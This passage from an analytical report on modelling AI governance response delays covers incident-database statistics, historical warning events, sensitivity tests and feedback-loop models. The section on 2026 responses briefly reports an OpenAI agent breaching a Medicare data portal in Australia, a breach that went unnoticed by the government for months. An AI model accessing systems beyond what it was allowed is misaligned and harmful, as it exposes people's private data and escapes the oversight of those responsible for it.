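Even 36 months may be too short a test. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives median estimates of 9 to 18 months for this stretch of progress, depending on the forecast, and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, so each forecast leaves at least a 10 percent chance that the stretch takes longer than 3.6 years. Forecasts also go out of date quickly, so a modeller who borrows from one should record which version it was. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that it had moved towards shorter timelines, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had brought forward his median date of late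 2029 for automated coding, which marks the start of the stretch and not its length.

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require companies to pace AI development, with "little setup time". An anonymous commenter on the project's blog disagrees. Writing a federal rule means publishing a draft, collecting comments and answering them, which the commenter says routinely takes 12 to 24 months. Companies can then sue, and a single judge can freeze the rule while the case runs. The comment is weak evidence, but the two estimates differ by as much as the length of the whole scenario. In the earlier calculation, starting a 20 percent safety share at month 12 instead of month 0 raised the probability of catastrophe from 51 to 69 percent, and a rule that took 24 months would arrive after the scenario had ended.

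### Measuring delays with incident records

Incident records should be a better guide than borrowed rates or imagined assessors. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated reports of AI incidents the way doctors treat reports of a disease, as an incomplete signal that depends on who is looking. Their study of deepfakes covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports.

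A rise in reports could mean that deepfakes had become more harmful, that more people had the tools, or that journalists had become more interested. To separate these explanations, Abraham and colleagues estimated how many incidents to expect each month from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, the number of Google searches for "deepfake", and a time trend. Their measure of risk is the gap between actual and expected incidents on a logarithmic scale, expressed in standard deviations.

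The study then compared average risk in the three months before each of 22 governance events with average risk in the three months after it. The table shows the six events that the study reports in detail. "Clear" means statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

| Event | Date | Change in risk (standard deviations) | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | No |
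| Facebook's deepfake detection contest | December 2019 | +1.77 | Yes, a rise |
| California law on election deepfakes | January 2020 | +1.09 | No |
| TikTok's rule on deepfakes | August 2020 | −1.78 | Yes, a fall |
| Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | No |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | No |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce harm because it controls what its users post, while international frameworks cannot reach anonymous people who already have the software. This is plausible, but there is too little data to justify modelling platform rules with a delay of under three months or laws as having no effect at all.

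Around the time of TikTok's rule, the database recorded 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so a three-month window contained fewer than one on average. One incident more or less could account for much of the change. The study's search for breaks in the series also dates the start of the quiet period to July 2020, a month before the rule, and a more detailed version labels the months up to September 2021 "COVID-era suppression". The same method finds an almost equally large rise after a contest to improve deepfake detection, which Abraham and colleagues suggest stimulated "adversarial discovery". Two large swings in opposite directions within nine months look more like noise in a very small sample than effects of the rule and the contest.

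The two results from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of whether those measures work. The Bletchley Declaration is not binding, so it contained no rule that could take effect. None of the AI Act's duties were in force during the three months after August 2024. Its transparency rules, which cover deepfakes, began to apply in August 2026, almost a year after the data end. With a fixed lag, a fully effective law and a useless one produce the same graph until the lag ends.

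A gradual effect would have been just as hard to see. Suppose a law eventually halves deepfake incidents, with a first-order delay of two years. Over its first three months, it would average 6 percent of its full effect, reducing incidents by 3 percent. The database recorded about 6.5 deepfake incidents a month after March 2022, or roughly 20 in three months. The law would therefore prevent about half an incident, while chance alone typically moves such a count by four or five. Even a law that halved incidents immediately would be difficult to detect. It would prevent about ten incidents in three months, but the difference between two such counts typically varies by more than five, and a study with 22 comparisons needs a larger difference to distinguish an effect from chance.

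A longer window doesn't solve the problem by itself, because more things change in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues also grouped the measures into four waves and compared the six months before each wave with the six months after it. Risk rose clearly after the waves of January 2020 and January 2022, which they attributed to an upward trend already under way. From February to September 2025, their risk measure returned almost to its long-run average, even though the database recorded more than 13 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. This could be a delayed effect of the measures of 2023 and 2024, but it is just as possible that the popularity of the eight programs on GitHub grew faster than their actual use, which would make the expected number of incidents too high. The study does not establish which explanation is correct.

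To tell a slow measure from an ineffective one, researchers would have to record the steps between the law and the harm, because incident counts alone cannot distinguish the two. If platforms have not yet changed their practices, the law may need more time. If they changed them long ago and incidents have not fallen relative to a similar group that the law doesn't cover, the law probably doesn't work.

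Better records make it possible to time a response. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days, and to report the miles they drive. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the state's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and Abraham and colleagues found a break in the series at the suspension. In the press-based database, the risk measure for autonomous vehicles rose after the suspension because newspapers were writing about it. The overall correlation between the two sources was only 0.12. Taking cars off the road has an immediate effect, so the case doesn't show how long a new safety standard would take to work.

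The database is more useful for one part of the delay, the time before anyone reports an incident. For autonomous vehicles, reports appeared 170 days after the incident on average, but the researchers' fitted curve has a median of only about 17 days and places roughly one report in eight more than a year after the incident. For deepfakes since 2021, the median is one day and the average is 17. If a model delayed every report by 170 days, the public would learn of most incidents far too late. Drawing each report's delay from a heavily skewed distribution, then adding the time officials need to react, would be more accurate, though the database does not record that reaction time.

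### Warning events and international agreements

International agreements have clearer dates. The Option Space examined well-known disasters and health crises to see whether a "warning shot", an event that makes an extreme future risk hard to ignore, tends to lead to an international agreement.

| Warning event | International response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No new agreement | – |
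| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 years |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions, on early notification and assistance | 5 months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Stricter International Health Regulations, 2005 | 2 years |
| Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | – |
| Ebola outbreak in West Africa, 2014 | No new binding agreement | – |
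| COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | About 5 years |

The four completed responses took about 2.4 years on average, but that figure leaves out the three cases in which no agreement came. A standard correction divides the total time spent waiting, including in those three cases, by the number of agreements. Three Mile Island adds seven years of waiting until Chernobyl, Ebola adds six until COVID-19, and Fukushima adds 15 so far. The total is about 37 years for four agreements, or more than nine years each. The seven cases are not a proper sample, and The Option Space chose them partly because they often come up in discussions of AI. The correction also assumes that an agreement is equally likely in every year after the event, which conflicts with theories of attention. Still, the gap between 2.4 and nine years shows how much a modeller can underestimate delays by collecting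 only successes. A simple remedy is to include a separate probability that no response ever comes.

Severity does not explain the differences, since Chernobyl and Fukushima both received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. The Option Space attributes the speed after Chernobyl largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. Radiation had also crossed borders, and scientists could trace it to a particular reactor. With COVID-19, by contrast, countries argued about the origin of the virus. In December 2021 they agreed to negotiate a treaty, which took more than three years to finish. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not take part.

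The length of a delay can depend heavily on the date from which it is counted. Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole but 13 years after scientists warned that certain chemicals could destroy ozone. Industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten of those 13 years. By the time of the discovery in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme had set up a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. A modeller who counts from 1985 leaves out the preparation that made the remaining delay short.

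A warning can also speed up the response to a later event. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry set up an institute in December 1979 to inspect its plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, seven years later, the institute became the template for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. In a model, incidents could add to a stock of preparedness that shortens the next delay. A run with a single large incident would then have a slower response than a run in which smaller incidents came before the large one.

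The Option Space gives reasons to doubt that AI warnings will readily lead to agreements. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it may be unclear whether a failure came from the model, from the way a company used it, or from an attacker. The nearest precedent is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It drew 100 million users in two months and helped bring about national AI safety institutes and changes to the EU's AI Act, but internationally it produced only non-binding declarations. The newsletter describes its list of conditions as a rough map rather than a predictive model, and these cases can support little more than a rough map.

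### Fast and slow responses in 2026

Recent events in the United States show how much the delay depends on who acts. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026 over a security vulnerability. The department did not wait for Congress to pass a new AI law, and the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had still not reached the House floor by mid-September. A single "US response delay" would misrepresent both the department and Congress. A simulation could instead include two routes: an order that takes effect within weeks but covers little, and a law that covers more but may take years or never pass.

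A fast order may also have little effect. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and it noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability in rival systems. The decision and implementation stages of the response delay were short, but the danger may have changed little. A modeller who counts the response as complete on the day of the order would assume a benefit that nobody has shown.

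An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). As with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, how much a reporting duty would have shortened this delay depends on when OpenAI itself discovered the breach.

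By November the Australian government was planning stricter rules, so the recognition delay took up about three of the first five months. The decision, implementation and effect delays have not ended. For now, a modeller can record this case only as a delay of more than five months, but leaving it out of an average until the rules are in force would be a mistake.

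## Testing whether the result depends on the assumed delay

When there is this little evidence for a delay, the best check is to change the delay and see whether the conclusion still holds. The tests need a definite conclusion, such as the one from the earlier example, where the yearly hazard starts at 0.5 percent and doubles every year. In that example, the gradual measure narrowly beats the immediate halving by year 6, removing 52 percent of the cumulative hazard compared with 50 percent.

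The table reruns the gradual measure with different assumptions. The middle columns give the hazard averted, in percentage points per year.

| Run | Averted at year 3 | Averted at year 6 | Cumulative hazard removed by year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (starts at year 2, average delay 3.3 years) | 1.0 | 22.4 | 52% |
| Average delay of 1.7 years | 1.8 | 29.1 | 74% |
| Average delay of 6.7 years | 0.6 | 14.4 | 32% |
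| Chain of three stages, same average | 0.3 | 22.3 | 44% |
| Fixed lag, same average | 0 | 32.0 | 38% |
| Starts at year 0 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 73% |
| Starts at year 4 | 0 | 14.4 | 23% |
| No growth in baseline hazard | 0.13 | 0.35 | 28% |
| No accumulation (a constant 45% cut from year 2) | 1.8 | 14.4 | 43% |
| Neither growth nor accumulation | 0.23 | 0.23 | 30% |

### Length, form and start date

The first test varies the length of the delay between the shortest and longest values that an informed person would defend. A conclusion fails if it reverses within that range. This one reverses with a small increase in the average delay, from 3.3 to 3.6 years, which puts the halving ahead.

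The next test changes the form of the delay but keeps its average. A conclusion that fails this test holds only for the form the modeller chose. With a chain of three stages or a fixed lag, the gradual measure does worse than the halving at year 6. By year 8, however, it removes between 72 and 85 percent of the cumulative hazard in all three forms. The conclusion that the gradual measure is better therefore holds for all three forms at year 8, but not at year 6.

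Moving the start date can expose two problems. First, a small shift may reverse the conclusion, as it does in this example if the measure starts about ten weeks late. Second, the late effect may disappear when the measure starts at year 0, in which case the result reflects only the fact that a measure does nothing before it begins. The example doesn't have this second problem, because the averted hazard still rises steeply with a start at year 0.

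### The horizon problem

The same measure would look much more effective in a study that stopped at year 6 of the original run than in one that stopped at year 3. It lowers the yearly hazard by about 1 percentage point at year 3 and by 22 points at year 6. It lowers the probability that a catastrophe has already happened by 0.4 points at year 3 and by 17 points at year 6.

The end date can also decide which of two measures looks useful. Stopping Kim's 15-year simulation earlier gives these results:

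| Simulation stops after | Burden cut by starting a year earlier | Burden cut by a rollout a year shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 45% | −0.5% |
| 3 years | 61% | 23% |
| 15 years | 64% | 30% |

After two years, the shorter rollout looks slightly harmful. Under Kim's definition, regulation reaches 10 percent coverage at 1.67 years however long the rollout takes. Coverage rises more steeply in the shorter rollout, so it is lower before that date. The advantage of the shorter rollout comes later, mostly in the third year.

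Even a long simulation can end too early to distinguish postponing a problem from preventing it. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, protected prevention budgets only postpone the point of no return to about year 38, while the full package of reforms avoids it. A 30-year simulation would show no point of no return under either policy.

The modeller should extend the run until the answer settles, if it does. In Kim's model the gap has almost closed by year 5, so another ten years would not change the answer. In the hazard example a catastrophe is practically certain by year 10 under the baseline, the gradual measure keeps getting stronger, and there is no natural end date. In that case the modeller should report results for several dates.

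### Shares, absolute effects and their causes

Studies should report results both as a share of the baseline risk and in absolute terms. Gan's agreed 24-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if all danger ends when one country finishes, but only from 99 to 79 percent if the other country's development continues. The pause removes about 95 percent of the cumulative hazard in the first case and roughly two thirds in the second. Its effect still depends heavily on when the danger ends, but less than it does when measured in percentage points.

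The last of these tests is to switch off the causes of a late effect one at a time. In the example, the rise between years 3 and 6 is smaller with either baseline growth or accumulation switched off, and disappears only with both off. If an author claims that a measure becomes more effective with experience, some of the rise should remain when the baseline stops growing.

Switching off growth in a forecast requires a baseline that doesn't already include the measure's effect. Cebrian and colleagues project recorded AI incidents to 2030 in three scenarios: more than 2,500 a month, around 1,000 a month, or fewer than in 2024. They attribute the decline in the lowest scenario to strong regulatory oversight and interpret the middle one as regulation slowing growth. A modeller who subtracted the effect of a new law from either of these two scenarios would count some regulation twice. Only the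 highest scenario, with unchecked adoption, could serve as a baseline without regulation.

### Letting incidents drive the measure

In all the runs above, the measure follows a fixed schedule. Many real measures are introduced in response to incidents instead. If such a measure works, it prevents the incidents that kept politicians interested, so support for it can fade.

Three equations are enough to show the loop. Let B be the yearly number of incidents without any measure, N the number that actually happen, M the share the measure prevents, and A the attention that incidents attract:

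N(t) = B · (1 − M(t))

A(t) = ½A(t − 1) + N(t)

M(t + 1) = A(t)/125

Half of each year's attention carries over to the next year, and each year's attention sets the following year's enforcement. The numbers are invented. With B at 100 and no attention before year 1, the first year's incidents lead to a measure that prevents 80 percent of incidents in year 2. The table compares this loop with a measure that stays at 80 percent, and with an all-or-nothing version in which the government enforces at 80 percent only if the previous year's attention was at least 80.

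| Year | Fixed by calendar | Enforcement follows attention | All-or-nothing enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 44 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 37 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 39 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 38 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 278 | 360 |

Without a measure there would be 600 incidents. The calendar version prevents 67 percent of them, the gradual loop 54 percent and the all-or-nothing version 40 percent. A published result fails the feedback test if the measure's benefit depends on enforcement staying strong after the incidents stop.

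In the long run, the gradual loop settles at

N = B/(1 + 0.016B)

which is 38 incidents a year when B is 100. The measure can never remove all incidents, because it needs some to keep going. The formula also gives another reason why a measure might appear to work late. It prevents 14 percent of incidents when B is 10, 62 percent when B is 100 and 94 percent when B is 1,000, since there is little to attract attention in the early years. But the same formula keeps incidents below 63 a year however large B becomes, which is too good to be true. It assumes that a sufficiently alarmed government can prevent almost anything and that its response keeps up with the growth.

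A longer memory helps. If 80 percent of attention carried over each year instead of half, incidents would stay at 20 from year 2 onward. A permanent agency with its own budget might have a similar effect. But memory also prolongs controversies, as *Stability of AI Governance Systems* shows. In that model, past controversy keeps a share γ of its influence at each step, and controversy generates more of itself with strength β. If one ignores the influence of trust, a controversy dies down only when β + γ is less than 1. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore lowers the limit on β from 0.5 to 0.2.

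Sahoo treats the attention that alarming events receive as an outside input, so the model omits this loop, but acknowledges that real actors may deliberately provoke outrage. A fuller model would let them do so, and companies might also try to keep incidents quiet.

The loop is hard to estimate from before-and-after comparisons. Abraham and colleagues compared the six months before and after each of 17 events involving self-driving cars. Uber suspended testing within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, so the "after" period includes both the crash's effects and the response to it. Measured risk fell after the US road-safety regulator's 2016 policy and rose after its 2017 policy, but neither change was statistically significant. To estimate the loop, researchers would need to know when each incident happened, how much attention it received and when enforcement changed.

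### Running many combinations of assumptions

Changing one assumption at a time can miss important combinations. In Gan's agreement model, a one-month restart delay brings the last workable date forward by 4.1 months at the normal monitoring cost, but by only 1.2 months at half that cost, because the scheduled end of the pause was then already setting the limit without the delay.

When countries have equal compute, the interaction between assumptions determines whether an agreement is possible. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months. At the normal monitoring cost, the agreement needs a window of 6.89 months, so it can't begin. At half the cost, it needs 3.45 months and could begin. Adding one month to restart raises the requirement to 4.45 months, which is slightly too long. A table that changed each assumption separately would not show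 these combined effects.

Methods for "deep uncertainty" deal with such combinations. Deep uncertainty means that people can't agree on the right model or on how likely each assumption is. An average over all possible outcomes then has little meaning, because nobody can justify the weights. Robust decision making, a method from the US research organisation RAND, looks for measures that do acceptably under most assumptions rather than the best measure under the most likely ones.

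The modeller lists the uncertain assumptions, the available measures and the outcomes people care about, then runs the model for hundreds or thousands of combinations. They use an algorithm to search for what the failures have in common, change the measure accordingly and run everything again. A related approach, dynamic adaptive planning, adds signposts, which are observable events that trigger a pre-agreed change of plan.

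The hazard example is small enough to show the idea with 27 combinations of start date, average delay and hazard growth rate, using three values of each. The growth rates are none, doubling every two years, and doubling every year. Each cell gives the shares of cumulative hazard that the gradual measure removes by year 6, listed from no growth to the fastest growth.

| Start of the measure | Average delay 1.7 years | Average delay 3.3 years | Average delay 6.7 years |
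|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 73–91% | 54–73% | 34–49% |
| Year 2 | 41–74% | 28–52% | 17–32% |
| Year 4 | 14–37% | 8–23% | 5–13% |

If removing 40 percent is acceptable, the measure succeeds in 13 of the 27 combinations. Of the 14 failures, 13 involve a start at year 4 or an average delay of 6.7 years, so the growth of the hazard explains little of the pattern, although people might argue about it most.

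The immediate halving removes 50 percent in every combination, but only because it starts on the first day. If it also started at year 4, it would remove between 17 and 38 percent and fail in every combination. Starting on time therefore matters more here than choosing between the two measures. An adaptive plan could prepare the halving in advance and introduce it if the gradual measure hadn't begun by year 2.

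The share of successes, 13 in 27, depends on which values the modeller put in the grid, so it should not be read as a 48 percent chance of success. Adding a start at year 5 would lower it, even though the modeller had learned nothing new about the world. Somebody also has to decide which outcomes are acceptable, which is a political choice. Every run of a model shares that model's omissions, so the grid should include different equations, such as the attention loop, as well as different numbers. Otherwise, running the model thousands of times could make the false precision that critics of system dynamics complain about even more persuasive.

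Writers on AI policy have suggested applying these methods to AI governance since at least 2023, but no published study appears to have done so. Kolt and colleagues describe AI regulation as a case of deep uncertainty, which is part of the argument for using these methods, but they don't simulate it.

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* bases its case for simulation on evidence from engineering students in Argentina. The temporary disruption of a teachers' strike could lead these students to drop out permanently if the curriculum was rigid. That is a good reason to include interactions in a model, but it doesn't show how long an AI law would take to have an effect.

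Jonas, Echo and colleagues propose Explore Policy, a sandbox that would simulate how different groups respond to AI. Their post describes two societies that begin to diverge within 12 months of adopting AI and become locked into their paths by year 3. The post gives precise figures, such as a 5 percent rise in employment in one society and a 15 percent fall in the other, but states that these cases do not come from real simulations. The figures would be easy to mistake for results if someone copied the table without that warning.

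### Questions for a published result

The table applies the tests to two results, Gan's agreed 24-month pause and Sahoo's protected budgets. In both, most of the benefit comes late. Gan's pause mainly makes development safer after the restart.

Gan's result depends most on the rule for when danger ends, which people can at least debate openly. Sahoo's model has no recovery term, and its result depends most on that omission, which changing the rates of loss cannot reveal.

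| Question | Gan: agreed pause | Sahoo: protected budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result survive different speeds? | Partly. The probability with the pause rises from 7 to 26 percent if full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18. | The date without reforms moves between year 8 and year 50. |
| What form does the delay take? | None for safety research, which protects at once. A lag would reduce the benefit. | Steady yearly losses. Sahoo acknowledges that real institutions can collapse suddenly. |
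| What if the measure starts later? | The pause starts at month 0, which is also the best date for a pause by the leader alone. | In the earlier rough calculation, a start in year 15 gains less than four years instead of 22. |
| What if the horizon changes? | The probability is 79 percent if the follower's development continues. | A 30-year run could not distinguish postponement from prevention. |
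| How large is the effect as a share and in absolute terms? | 95 percent of cumulative hazard, or 73 points. If the follower continues, about two thirds, or 20 points. | 20 extra years. The result includes no probability of harm. |
| What remains without accumulation or growth? | Without extra safety knowledge, even an early 12-month pause lowers a single lab's risk only from 75 to about 70 percent. | Without losses from delegation, the rough calculation gives year 36 even with no protected budgets. |
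| Does the measure respond to events? | Discovered cheating ends the pause, but AI incidents do not affect it. | Delegation responds to falling capacity. Public attention is an outside input. |
| Could the equations have produced the opposite result? | Yes. A late pause that adds no safety knowledge raises the risk. | No. Capacity can never rise. |
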